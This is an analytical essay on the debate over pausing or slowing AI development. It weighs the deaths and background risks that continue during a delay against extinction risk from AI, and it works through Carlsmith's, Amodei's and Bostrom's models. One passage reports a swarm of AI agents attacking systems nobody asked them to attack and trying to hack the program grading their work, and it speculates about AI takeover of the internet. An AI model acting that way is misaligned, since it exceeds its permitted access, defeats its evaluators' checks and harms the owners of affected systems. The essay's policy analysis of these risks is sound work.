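Carlsmith compares the danger from AI with the dangers that continue while the world waits. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion, die each year. He also puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other non-AI threats at about 0.1% a year. A safe superintelligence might remove both dangers, so another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the world loses by waiting. He thinks the reduction would have to be somewhere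 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and he expects early safety research to achieve that quite easily. He concludes that at least a few years of delay would be worthwhile, and possibly many more.

Carlsmith also criticizes other advocates on these grounds. Some talk as though restraint would be justified even if the risk were 1% or less, without asking how fast safety research is reducing it. Some want a formal proof of safety, or something close to a consensus, before development resumes. He objects that the other dangers continue during the wait. If ten more years of research would barely reduce the risk from AI, waiting for certainty could leave humanity worse off than proceeding with some of that risk remaining.

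He worries most about the harm that could come from enforcing restraint. A national regulator can approve AI models without building any, much as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft that other people make. He sees no comparable neutral regulator for rival countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body would need to see how it worked, and the United States would expect the secrets to reach China. Governments might respond by merging their projects, or one country might use military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else, and either would concentrate power. He also takes seriously the chance that democracies would lose ground to dictatorships, and says that people who discuss AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off.

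Gains in efficiency also limit how long a pause could last in practice. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and Carlsmith cites one estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this research, but policing it completely would require surveillance he calls "extremely scary in itself". For these reasons, he wants governments to build the means to stop AI development and to use them when the evidence calls for it, and he thinks a pause of a few years is more realistic than one of several decades.

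Critics can accept this framework and still reject the conclusion. Carlsmith calls it a "basic intuition" that early research would cut the risk by enough each year to justify delay. He also assumes that AI takeover is a realistic danger so that he can examine the other objections to restraint. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out Barnett's main disagreement with advocates, which is about the size of the risk. If the risk is only a tenth of a percent, no delay can reduce it by a full percentage point.

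Carlsmith asks such a person in return what they would support if they changed their mind about the danger. He thinks arguments about restraint sometimes fail to face this problem directly. If opponents admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but still rule one out, he says their position for that case amounts to "then our plan is to die". He adds in a footnote that restraint could make things worse in other cases, so even a critic who accepts the danger may have reason to oppose a particular scheme.

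Some advocates hope to avoid much of the cost by slowing only the dangerous kind of AI. A reader suggested this to Barnett, noting that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biology without being a general-purpose agent. Barnett answered that medicine needs far more than discoveries. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects the greatest benefits to come from general-purpose agents that can do the work of a whole economy, and these are also the systems that worry advocates.

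Carlsmith is more hopeful about specialized tools but warns advocates not to play down what they would give up. If these tools cured some diseases during a slowdown, fewer people would die waiting. But some benefits would still be lost unless the tools could do everything that superintelligence could.

### Pacing or pausing

In two essays, Dario Amodei asks for less restraint than Carlsmith is prepared to consider. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has been improving much faster because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The swarm did little damage, but he fears that within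 six to twelve months a similar one could take over the entire internet.

The incident is evidence against an argument Barnett made in January. He wrote that current models behaved ethically in the vast majority of conversations and that he saw no sign of an elaborate deception. He also argued that technologies such as cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, so halting development would mostly interrupt this process. The incident shows that models which are polite in conversation can behave very differently when many of them work together with little supervision. It doesn't prove that AI systems are secretly plotting, and the developers did learn from it.

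Amodei agrees with Barnett that people learn by studying real systems. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. He expects progress to seem fast even with the slowdown.

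Besides cures, he lists faster economic growth and a possible revival of democracy among the benefits of AI. He says less about the drawbacks of slowing down. He says a coordinated slowdown would gain time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. That covers losses to companies and to a country, but patients who need a cure next year would still have to wait if the slowdown delayed it, however well the companies coordinated.

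In the November essay, Amodei says he would not go as far as a pause because authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, its benefits are too great to give up, and people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks developers and governments can make the risk "very small" with the right choices, so he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice.

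The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause as soon as possible, disputes that last point. Lifland writes that it will take more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI in the research. If he is right, Amodei's proposed pacing would end while the risk was still substantial. The group would support resuming development if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, but only as slowly as possible without losing the race.

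The group also modelled how long Amodei's proposals would delay powerful AI. It assumed that from January 2027 every company would have to observe his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days with each improved model. In the median result, AI became able to fully automate AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain. A two-month delay would mean far fewer missed cures than a year's delay, but also far less extra time for safety research.

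Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly the risk would fall, but also about when to stop waiting. Amodei wants safety work to keep up with more capable models, while Lifland's AI Futures Project wants high confidence before anyone builds dangerous ones, which could take many years. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait would add about one percentage point of existential risk from other causes. Roughly 600 million people would also die from all causes during those ten years, though superintelligence might not have been able to save them all. The AI Futures Project could still be right to wait, but it would need to show that the later years bring enough extra safety to justify those losses.

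China complicates both plans. Carlsmith gives an example in which two rival countries might both hold back, contrary to the common assumption that rivals will race whatever happens. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, racing looks better than letting it win. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning. Both countries might therefore prefer to hold back as long as each expects the other to. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, which Carlsmith acknowledges could happen.

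### Who has to justify what?

Another reply to the critics is about their wording. Barnett had compared a law that blocks cures to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, but a LessWrong reader argued that such a law only fails to help. The reader later conceded that a patient who dies has been harmed, but still blamed the disease and not the people who slowed the research. On this view, people have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless they have already paid for it through public funds.

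The reader objected mainly that calling a pause harmful puts the burden of proof on its defenders before anyone has looked at the evidence. The reader suggested saying that heavy regulation has a cost in human lives, and noted that Bostrom seemed careful to use the word "cost" in the 2026 paper. Even that wording treats rapid development as normal and a pause as the departure from it.

Barnett is right on the narrow point that blocking a rescue is usually worse than declining to attempt one. If someone pulls away a rope that a passer-by has thrown to a drowning man, most people would partly blame him for the death. But in Barnett's example, the operation endangers nobody except the patient. The reader had allowed that blocking a cure could harm the patient, provided that developing it posed no serious danger to others, and advocates and critics disagree about whether AI development meets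 that condition. Suppose the anaesthetic might leak into the ward and kill everyone there. Whoever stopped the operation would still be leaving the patient to die, but could be right to do so, depending on how likely the leak was and whether the surgeon could fix the problem first.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the developers. He and Scott Alexander disagree over whether campaigners should concentrate on persuading AI researchers to stop work. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. In a heading, he calls building such a thing "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not only because of its results. Barnett instead presumes in favour of the freedom to innovate, which he credits with lifting billions out of poverty. He can't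 think of a clear historical case in which general caution about a momentous change proved wise, and he doubts, for example, that Britain should have industrialized more slowly.

Neither presumption can replace an estimate of the risk. Almost any activity "might" kill everyone if the word covers a chance of one in a trillion, so Mowshowitz's rule needs a threshold. Barnett's needs one too, because few people would defend a company's freedom to run a 10% risk of human extinction. As a practical compromise for rules within a country, Carlsmith suggests that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those nuclear plants and airlines make now, and get an independent body to approve it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but lets it proceed once it meets the standard.

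Whoever carries the burden of proof, both sides should count benefits and losses over the same period. If critics count each death during a pause as the loss of a thousand years, because superintelligence would let people live that long, they should also count extinction as the loss of a thousand years for each of eight billion people. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a catastrophe would destroy living people's chance of an enormously long future along with the rest of their natural lives. Longer lives therefore raise the stakes on both sides and do not by themselves favour speed. Likewise, anyone who counts the future generations who would flourish after a successful launch must also count those who would never exist after a failed one.

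### Risk without consent

Smith reported that Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Part of his accusation was that the companies are risking other people's lives. A patient can accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation, but can't accept that chance on behalf of the neighbours. Superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who have never used AI and people too young to be asked, while a few companies and governments decide whether to build it.

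Critics can answer that the patients who would die during a pause have not consented to that either. An 80-year-old with heart disease might accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and any single policy overrides one of them. If every person had a veto, nobody could build a power station. These objections rule out requiring unanimous consent, but the two groups are still in different positions. The 20-year-old would face a new danger that other people had created, while the 80-year-old would lose a possible rescue from a danger that already existed. Many people think this difference matters, but that enough deaths could outweigh it.

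The usual substitute for individual consent is a public decision. Amodei gives this as a further reason to slow down, since society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate. This argument supports whatever the public chooses after hearing the evidence, and the public might choose speed. Some people who worry about AI also distrust public decision-making. Grace describes acquaintances who seem to regard the public as a wild god that campaigners would be reckless to wake. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous, and she wants to tell people more about what they could lose from unchecked AI development.

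## What safety advocates have written about costs

Reading what advocates have written can settle two of the critics' claims: that advocates don't acknowledge the costs of restraint, and that they don't put numbers on them. An author can address a cost in four steps. The first is to name it, for instance by writing that a pause would delay new medicines. The second is to explain how that would happen, perhaps because the paused AI systems would have done much of the research. The third is to estimate the size of the cost, and the fourth is to weigh it against the danger that the pause would remove. Advocates often weigh a cost in words without having estimated it.

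This section draws on eleven well-known public appeals, policy proposals and longer analyses from 2022 to 2026. They are not a random sample, and including an essay titled *The costs of caution* (Kelsey Piper, 2023) makes advocates look more candid about costs than a random sample would. Petition organizers need thousands of people who disagree with each other to sign the same few sentences, so the lack of a cost estimate in a petition is weaker evidence that advocates ignored costs than the same omission in a long paper.

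### Public appeals

The shortest appeal is a single sentence from 2023, signed by hundreds of prominent people, who want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as evidence that experts broadly agree on the danger. The signers don't propose a particular measure, so they had no specific costs to discuss.

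In the Future of Life Institute's open letter (2023), the signers asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed within a year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The signers end by looking forward to a "long AI summer" in which society benefits from the systems it already has, but they do not count the benefits that a pause would postpone.

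The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, answered objections separately in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One question was whether a pause would slow progress and let other countries catch up. The institute answered that only the largest training runs would stop and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but it didn't estimate what the postponed progress was worth. It also conceded that the safeguards it wanted would take longer than six months to build, so anyone estimating the proposal's costs would need to know whether the signers wanted the pause to last until the safeguards were ready.

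The institute also argued that the benefits of caution can make up for the progress it delays. In the 1970s biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The institute credits those rules with huge progress in biotechnology. If AI worked the same way, a pause might cause no overall loss in the long run, but one example from biology is weak evidence that it would.

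The omission is more serious when a proposed ban has no end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), signed by 71,390 people, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. An introductory note says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, looks forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance" built on such tools. Because the organizers credit these benefits to tools that the ban would not cover, the ban seems to give up very little. Carlsmith warns advocates against creating that impression.

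In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Developing those means would require little sacrifice compared with using them. The signers mention that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, which hints that one that did would lose ground to rivals, but they don't mention what people would lose if everyone slowed down together.

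Amodei signed the letter, and his essays describe the benefits of AI at length, so a short letter is weak evidence of what its signers have considered.

### Proposals for a long halt

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Their introduction lists five drawbacks in a single sentence: the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, authoritarians might gain some new opportunities, the United States would give up its lead, secrets might leak through inspections, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The introduction gives no figures for these losses. They conclude that the halt is still worth pursuing because racing ahead is more dangerous.

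Safety advocates do give figures for the danger. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that societies already guard against far less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry. But someone choosing between a ten-year halt and a thirty-year one also needs to know the drawbacks of the extra twenty years. These grow at different rates. For example, the losses from delayed medicine mount every year, while inspectors can leak a particular secret only once.

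The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a worldwide halt. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of an online supplement, deals directly with people who are dying now. "Delaying superintelligence literally costs lives", Yudkowsky and Soares write, because superintelligence could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and ageing. They then withdraw the point because they expect a superintelligence built in a rush to kill the same people.

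This argument reduces the expected loss from a delay in proportion to the chance that a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone. If a safe version would have saved a million people during the delay, and a rushed one had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from waiting would be 50,000 lives. At the 10% chance that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, it would be 900,000. The danger might still outweigh that loss, but the argument removes nearly all of the loss only for readers who are already almost certain of disaster.

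Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest other ways to help the sick: ordinary medical research, narrow AI, and preserving dead people's brains until medicine can revive them. They expect that an AI capable of offering immortality could "almost surely" restore a properly preserved brain. Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, so revival, like superintelligent medicine, is still a hope and can't simply cancel the cost.

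The AI Futures Project estimated how many months Amodei's proposals would delay powerful AI. Anyone who wants to count the deaths or lost income from a delay first needs an estimate of its length.

### How slowing down became a respectable subject

Some advocates had weighed the costs of delay years before these appeals. In 2015 the effective altruist Nick Beckstead used survey results to compare the danger from AI with other dangers that AI might help to remove. He found that speeding up AI "could easily result in reduced net exposure" to the worst catastrophes. The quotation comes from *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which made nearly the opposite complaint to Barnett's current one.

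Barnett describes a taboo against mentioning the costs of a pause. About three years earlier, Grace described a "quasi-taboo" against proposing to slow AI down at all. In her experience, people who feared extinction would spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismiss a slowdown as too ambitious. If both are right about the people around them, opinion in the community changed a great deal in that time.

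Grace's essay answers the objections she had collected, many of which concern costs. Some people feared that slowing American developers would let less careful ones win. Others thought a campaign to slow AI would make enemies of AI researchers, many of whom were friends of the safety community. Grace replied that many researchers also see AI as a serious danger, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world.

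She took the medical cost less seriously. She described people who feared that their generation would die "on the cusp of a utopian eternity", but listed this among motives that were "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". Later in the essay she acknowledged that slower AI had "real personal costs", but doubted that the dilemma was real, because narrow AI systems might also help people live longer. Her classification seems unfair to the objection because, although wanting to live to see the cures is self-interested, people can also object out of concern for billions of strangers who might die before the cures arrive.

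Critics could use some of her own evidence to support their case. To show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, she wrote that the FDA had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If a working vaccine would otherwise have arrived sooner, the ban is also an example of restraint causing deaths.

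Grace looked more closely at the danger of losing to a rival. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs one unit. If only one builds it and the world survives, the builder takes the other's property, worth ten units. If AI destroys the world, both lose ten units. With a 50% chance of destruction, building alone loses one unit on average, so a player should not build if the rival doesn't. If the rival does build, the player loses six units on average by building too and ten by not building, so the player should build.

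With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, the player should copy the rival. Grace made up the payoffs, as she says, and they understate how bad extinction would be. If extinction counted as a loss of a thousand units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to just under 1%. The model shows how to weigh one cost of restraint, but it can't be used to estimate that cost in the real world because its units are invented.

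She ended with a tentative "yes" to slowing down. Barnett and Carlsmith are both among the people she thanked for discussion or encouragement.

### Piper's essay

A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's letter made a pause in AI development a public issue. Josh Cason, a Twitter user, objected to a pause on behalf of people with terminal illnesses who might not live until Christmas. Piper, a journalist who favoured much slower development, thought the objection deserved "a full airing" and gave it one in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

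She began with the roughly 150,000 people who die every day, nearly all of causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. Tens of thousands of top researchers were working in biomedicine, she wrote, but once AI could do their jobs, hundreds of millions of AI copies might join them. If people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200, she thought there was a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving.

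Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living beyond the next few years. She still wanted to slow down because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high. She also criticized advocates who ask why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys". In her view, the hopes and the fears both rest on the assumption that AI may become able to do everything people can and much more.

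Piper states the cost of a delay plainly, but 150,000 a day is only an upper limit on the deaths it would cause. She also doesn't say how long the slowdown would last or how likely a catastrophe is, so readers can't check her judgement with a calculation.

Some of her readers gave reasons to lower the estimate. One noted that scientists designed the covid vaccines very quickly, and that trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. Another replied that AI could speed up those stages too. A third asked why the companies that owned such systems would look after the poor, when people already die of diseases that medicine can cure. One reader, who had thought about the question while losing a wife to illness, still favoured caution.

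Another supporter of a slowdown wanted Piper to stress that the costs, though large, were small compared with the risks. The same reader wrote in 2023 that slowing down for years or decades "is costly, and advocates of slowdown should recognize this", which is also the critics' first demand.

### The pause debate

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would help. The organizers found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one.

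The participants argued mostly about whether a pause would backfire. Nora Belrose expected it to push the least careful researchers into countries that had not paused and to tie up safety research in government approvals. She also thought safety researchers needed advanced models to study. Quintin Pope was more worried that regulation would concentrate AI in a few large companies. Barnett warned that a temporary pause might last indefinitely, as some supposedly temporary bans on other technologies have. He was willing to consider licensing, however.

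David Manheim, who favoured a regulator for advanced models, answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, citing the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Holly Elmore, who was already leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, argued that campaigners should take their case to the public. Barnett persuaded one participant that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and Belrose persuaded the same participant that the two sides differed mainly in their predictions rather than their values.

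In a review of the debate, Scott Alexander estimated the danger of never building advanced AI. He gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thought that without it, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or sliding towards collapse within a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, seven times the background risk that Carlsmith assumes. The figures are not quite comparable, since Alexander included social collapse and expected the worst problems to take a few generations to arrive. He still didn't conclude that developers should hurry, since a short, careful pause might make AI much safer while adding little to the other dangers.

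Two later analyses go through all four steps. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated the cost of current and expected safety rules at 1% to 2% of the cost of training a model, and judged that worth paying for a lower risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith compared the harm from each year of waiting with how much that year would reduce the risk.

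### Where the complaint fits

| Document | Names a cost | Describes it | Estimates it | Weighs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Signers look forward to an "AI summer" with existing systems |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Signers ask for priority and propose no measure |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Organizers expect the benefits to come from AI tools |
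| Pacing letter, 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | Signers mention the pressure not to slow down alone |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 (introduction) | Yes | Partly | No | In words | Five drawbacks in one sentence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (online supplement) | Yes | Yes | No | In words | Delay "costs lives", but rushing kills the same people |
| Grace, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Race model with invented payoffs |
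| Piper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | In words | 150,000 deaths a day, an upper limit |
| Pause debate, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly in words | Alexander's review gives a figure for a future without AI |
| Alexander, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | With figures | 1% to 2% of training costs |
| Carlsmith, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | With figures | Yearly deaths and background risk against the fall in AI risk |

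The complaint that advocates don't acknowledge costs is true of the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and mostly true of the pacing letter, but false of both proposals and all five analyses. The complaint that they don't quantify costs is more accurate. It is true of the proposals and largely true of the 2022 and 2023 analyses, which give a few figures but don't estimate the cost of a particular delay. It is false only of the two most recent analyses.

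Advocates also give fewer figures for more demanding measures. Alexander's estimate covers disclosure, testing and auditing. Carlsmith's covers delay under ideal conditions, and he is most confident about the first few years. The longest halts could have the largest costs, but their supporters list drawbacks or hope that AI tools will make up for the losses, rather than estimating them. A LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had written about the costs of pausing too early, which is a gap in the literature.

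Scher and colleagues reason from a 10% probability of extinction, although nobody knows the real probability. Advocates can fairly say that nobody knows how many lives superintelligence would save, but a rough range for the costs would be no less defensible than the 10% figure.

Carlsmith suggests why advocates neglect one cost, the chance that dictatorships would gain ground. Some doubt that permanent dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction. Others doubt that anybody could control a superintelligence, in which case it would hardly matter who built it. He also wonders whether some people avoid the subject because they fear that talk of a race with China is itself harmful.

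Surveys could show whether these documents are typical, but there is little survey evidence so far. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI developers could halt dangerous work together, cites a survey of 51 experts. Of these, 98% agreed that developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The second statement is easy to accept because each expert can decide what "sufficiently" means. It also doesn't specify how long the pause would last or what its downsides would be. It would be more informative to ask advocates how many years of delayed medicine they would accept for a given fall in the risk of extinction, but nobody seems to have done so.

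### What risk would the critics accept?

If safety advocates should estimate the losses from a delay, critics who want faster AI development should say how much risk of extinction they would accept to avoid that delay.

Jensen Huang forecasts a probability of zero by 2030 but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Hanson asks for concrete reasons to think AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies, but he doesn't set a limit either. Barnett comes closer. He accepts that a delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction enough, but he doesn't say how large the reduction would have to be.

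Some readers of Planned Obsolescence discussed the question more directly than these critics do. One repeated a popular analogy about deciding whether to board a plane when half its engineers see a 10% chance of a crash that kills everyone. Another pointed out that the destination matters, because almost nobody would take that risk to visit an ordinary country, but some might take it to reach a world without disease or poverty. A third added that a safe landing wouldn't guarantee arrival in such a world.

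Bostrom gives the fullest answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but is also in danger while waiting. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His model therefore has no fixed limit on acceptable risk. As Carlsmith explains it, the decision depends on how fast the risk falls with each year of waiting, even if it starts at 99%.

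## How many lives a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, of disease, ageing and other causes. Nick Bostrom starts from the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the fullest attempt so far to work out how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence.

Like Piper's daily figure, this is an upper limit on the number of lives lost to a delay. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and had an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay would result in about 25 million more deaths in expectation.

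Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers his comparison with a heart patient, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while a patient who refuses surgery still has the disease. How long the patient should wait depends on how quickly surgery improves and how quickly the disease kills. In his estimates, Bostrom counts only people who exist now and defines the catastrophe probability as the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone.

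### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

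If the probability of catastrophe is x, an immediate launch gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom considers this cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. When a reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, he agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on that figure, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

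An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. Another reader imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live to such ages. That would raise the world average by about four and a half hours, so the acceptable risk would be close to zero.

### When to stop waiting

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, the yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The probability of catastrophe, P, is assumed to fall at a steady rate k.

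If everyone waits one more year, the risk falls by about k × P, which improves each survivor's chance of living another 1,400 years. People also live one ordinary year while they wait. But a fraction m0 of them die during the year, and each of those loses a (1 − P) chance of the 1,400 years. The gains and losses balance when

P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

While the risk is above this level, waiting raises life expectancy. Once the risk falls below it, people should launch. Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same condition as a formula for the best launch date:

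wait = (1/k) × ln[initial risk × (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

If the initial risk is 50% and k = 0.1, the balance point is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the risk takes roughly nine and a half years to fall that far. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years because he compounds the 10% yearly. Waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

So a model that critics cite to argue for speed can support a longer delay than some safety advocates want. Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years is realistic, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two.

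The best wait depends heavily on the pace of safety research. With the same initial risk of 50%, it is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die while the risk barely fell. A reader who recomputed the table of waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found one misprint. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

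Nobody knows the value of k. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that no one has measured how much protection safety research produces. In a scenario Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from a given model every 2.9 months. At Bostrom's rate of 10% a year, halving it would take six and a half years.

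Another weakness is that Bostrom's constant death rate makes early delay look much deadlier than it is. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which for eight billion people means 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. The real number is 62 million, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die later. Using today's actual death rate in the formula lengthens the wait in the example from 9.4 years to about 20. The true answer would be somewhat below 20, since the people now alive would age during the wait.

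One reader feared that people who repeated the calculation every year would always find a reason to wait a few more years. In this version of the model they would not, because the balance point depends only on the rates, not on when the waiting began. A year into a nine-year wait, the formula gives eight more years. Bostrom notes that in practice postponement could still go on indefinitely if the people in charge were always healthy enough to benefit from waiting.

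### How other assumptions change the wait

Bostrom adds three complications: people may care less about benefits in the distant future, life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, and most people dislike gambling with their lives. The table shows the best length of delay if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
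| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The discount rate is the percentage by which people value a benefit less for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. At the same discount rate, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44%, rather than 97%.

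The better life would be after launch, the sooner people should want to launch, but only up to a point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that even if that life were infinitely valuable, people should still wait about three and a half years, given an initial risk of 50%, the 3% discount rate and 10% progress. During that time, safety research improves their chance of reaching that life faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

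Risk aversion lengthens the wait again. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though the average outcome is no worse than refusing. Bostrom models this by giving each extra year less value than the one before. The best wait in the 50% case rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, but people would still launch at a risk of about 21%.

These figures are averages across everyone alive, and individual interests vary widely. By the basic formula, an immediate launch would be best for an 80-year-old with eight years left at any risk below about 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, and loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor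 have less to lose and less time to wait.

Some people feel that a life is complete at about 70, which would weaken that argument. Bostrom replies that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, and that old people still value their time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

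### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities to help them. After that, progress would slow as they ran out of easier problems.

In one version of the model, the system is available today, and launching it immediately would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about three and a half months, at 25% a year for the following year, at 5% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which still leaves a risk of about 26%.

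The pauses recommended in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, exactly the times at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. He gives plausible reasons to expect a burst of progress, but the recommended pauses largely reflect how long he assumed it would last.

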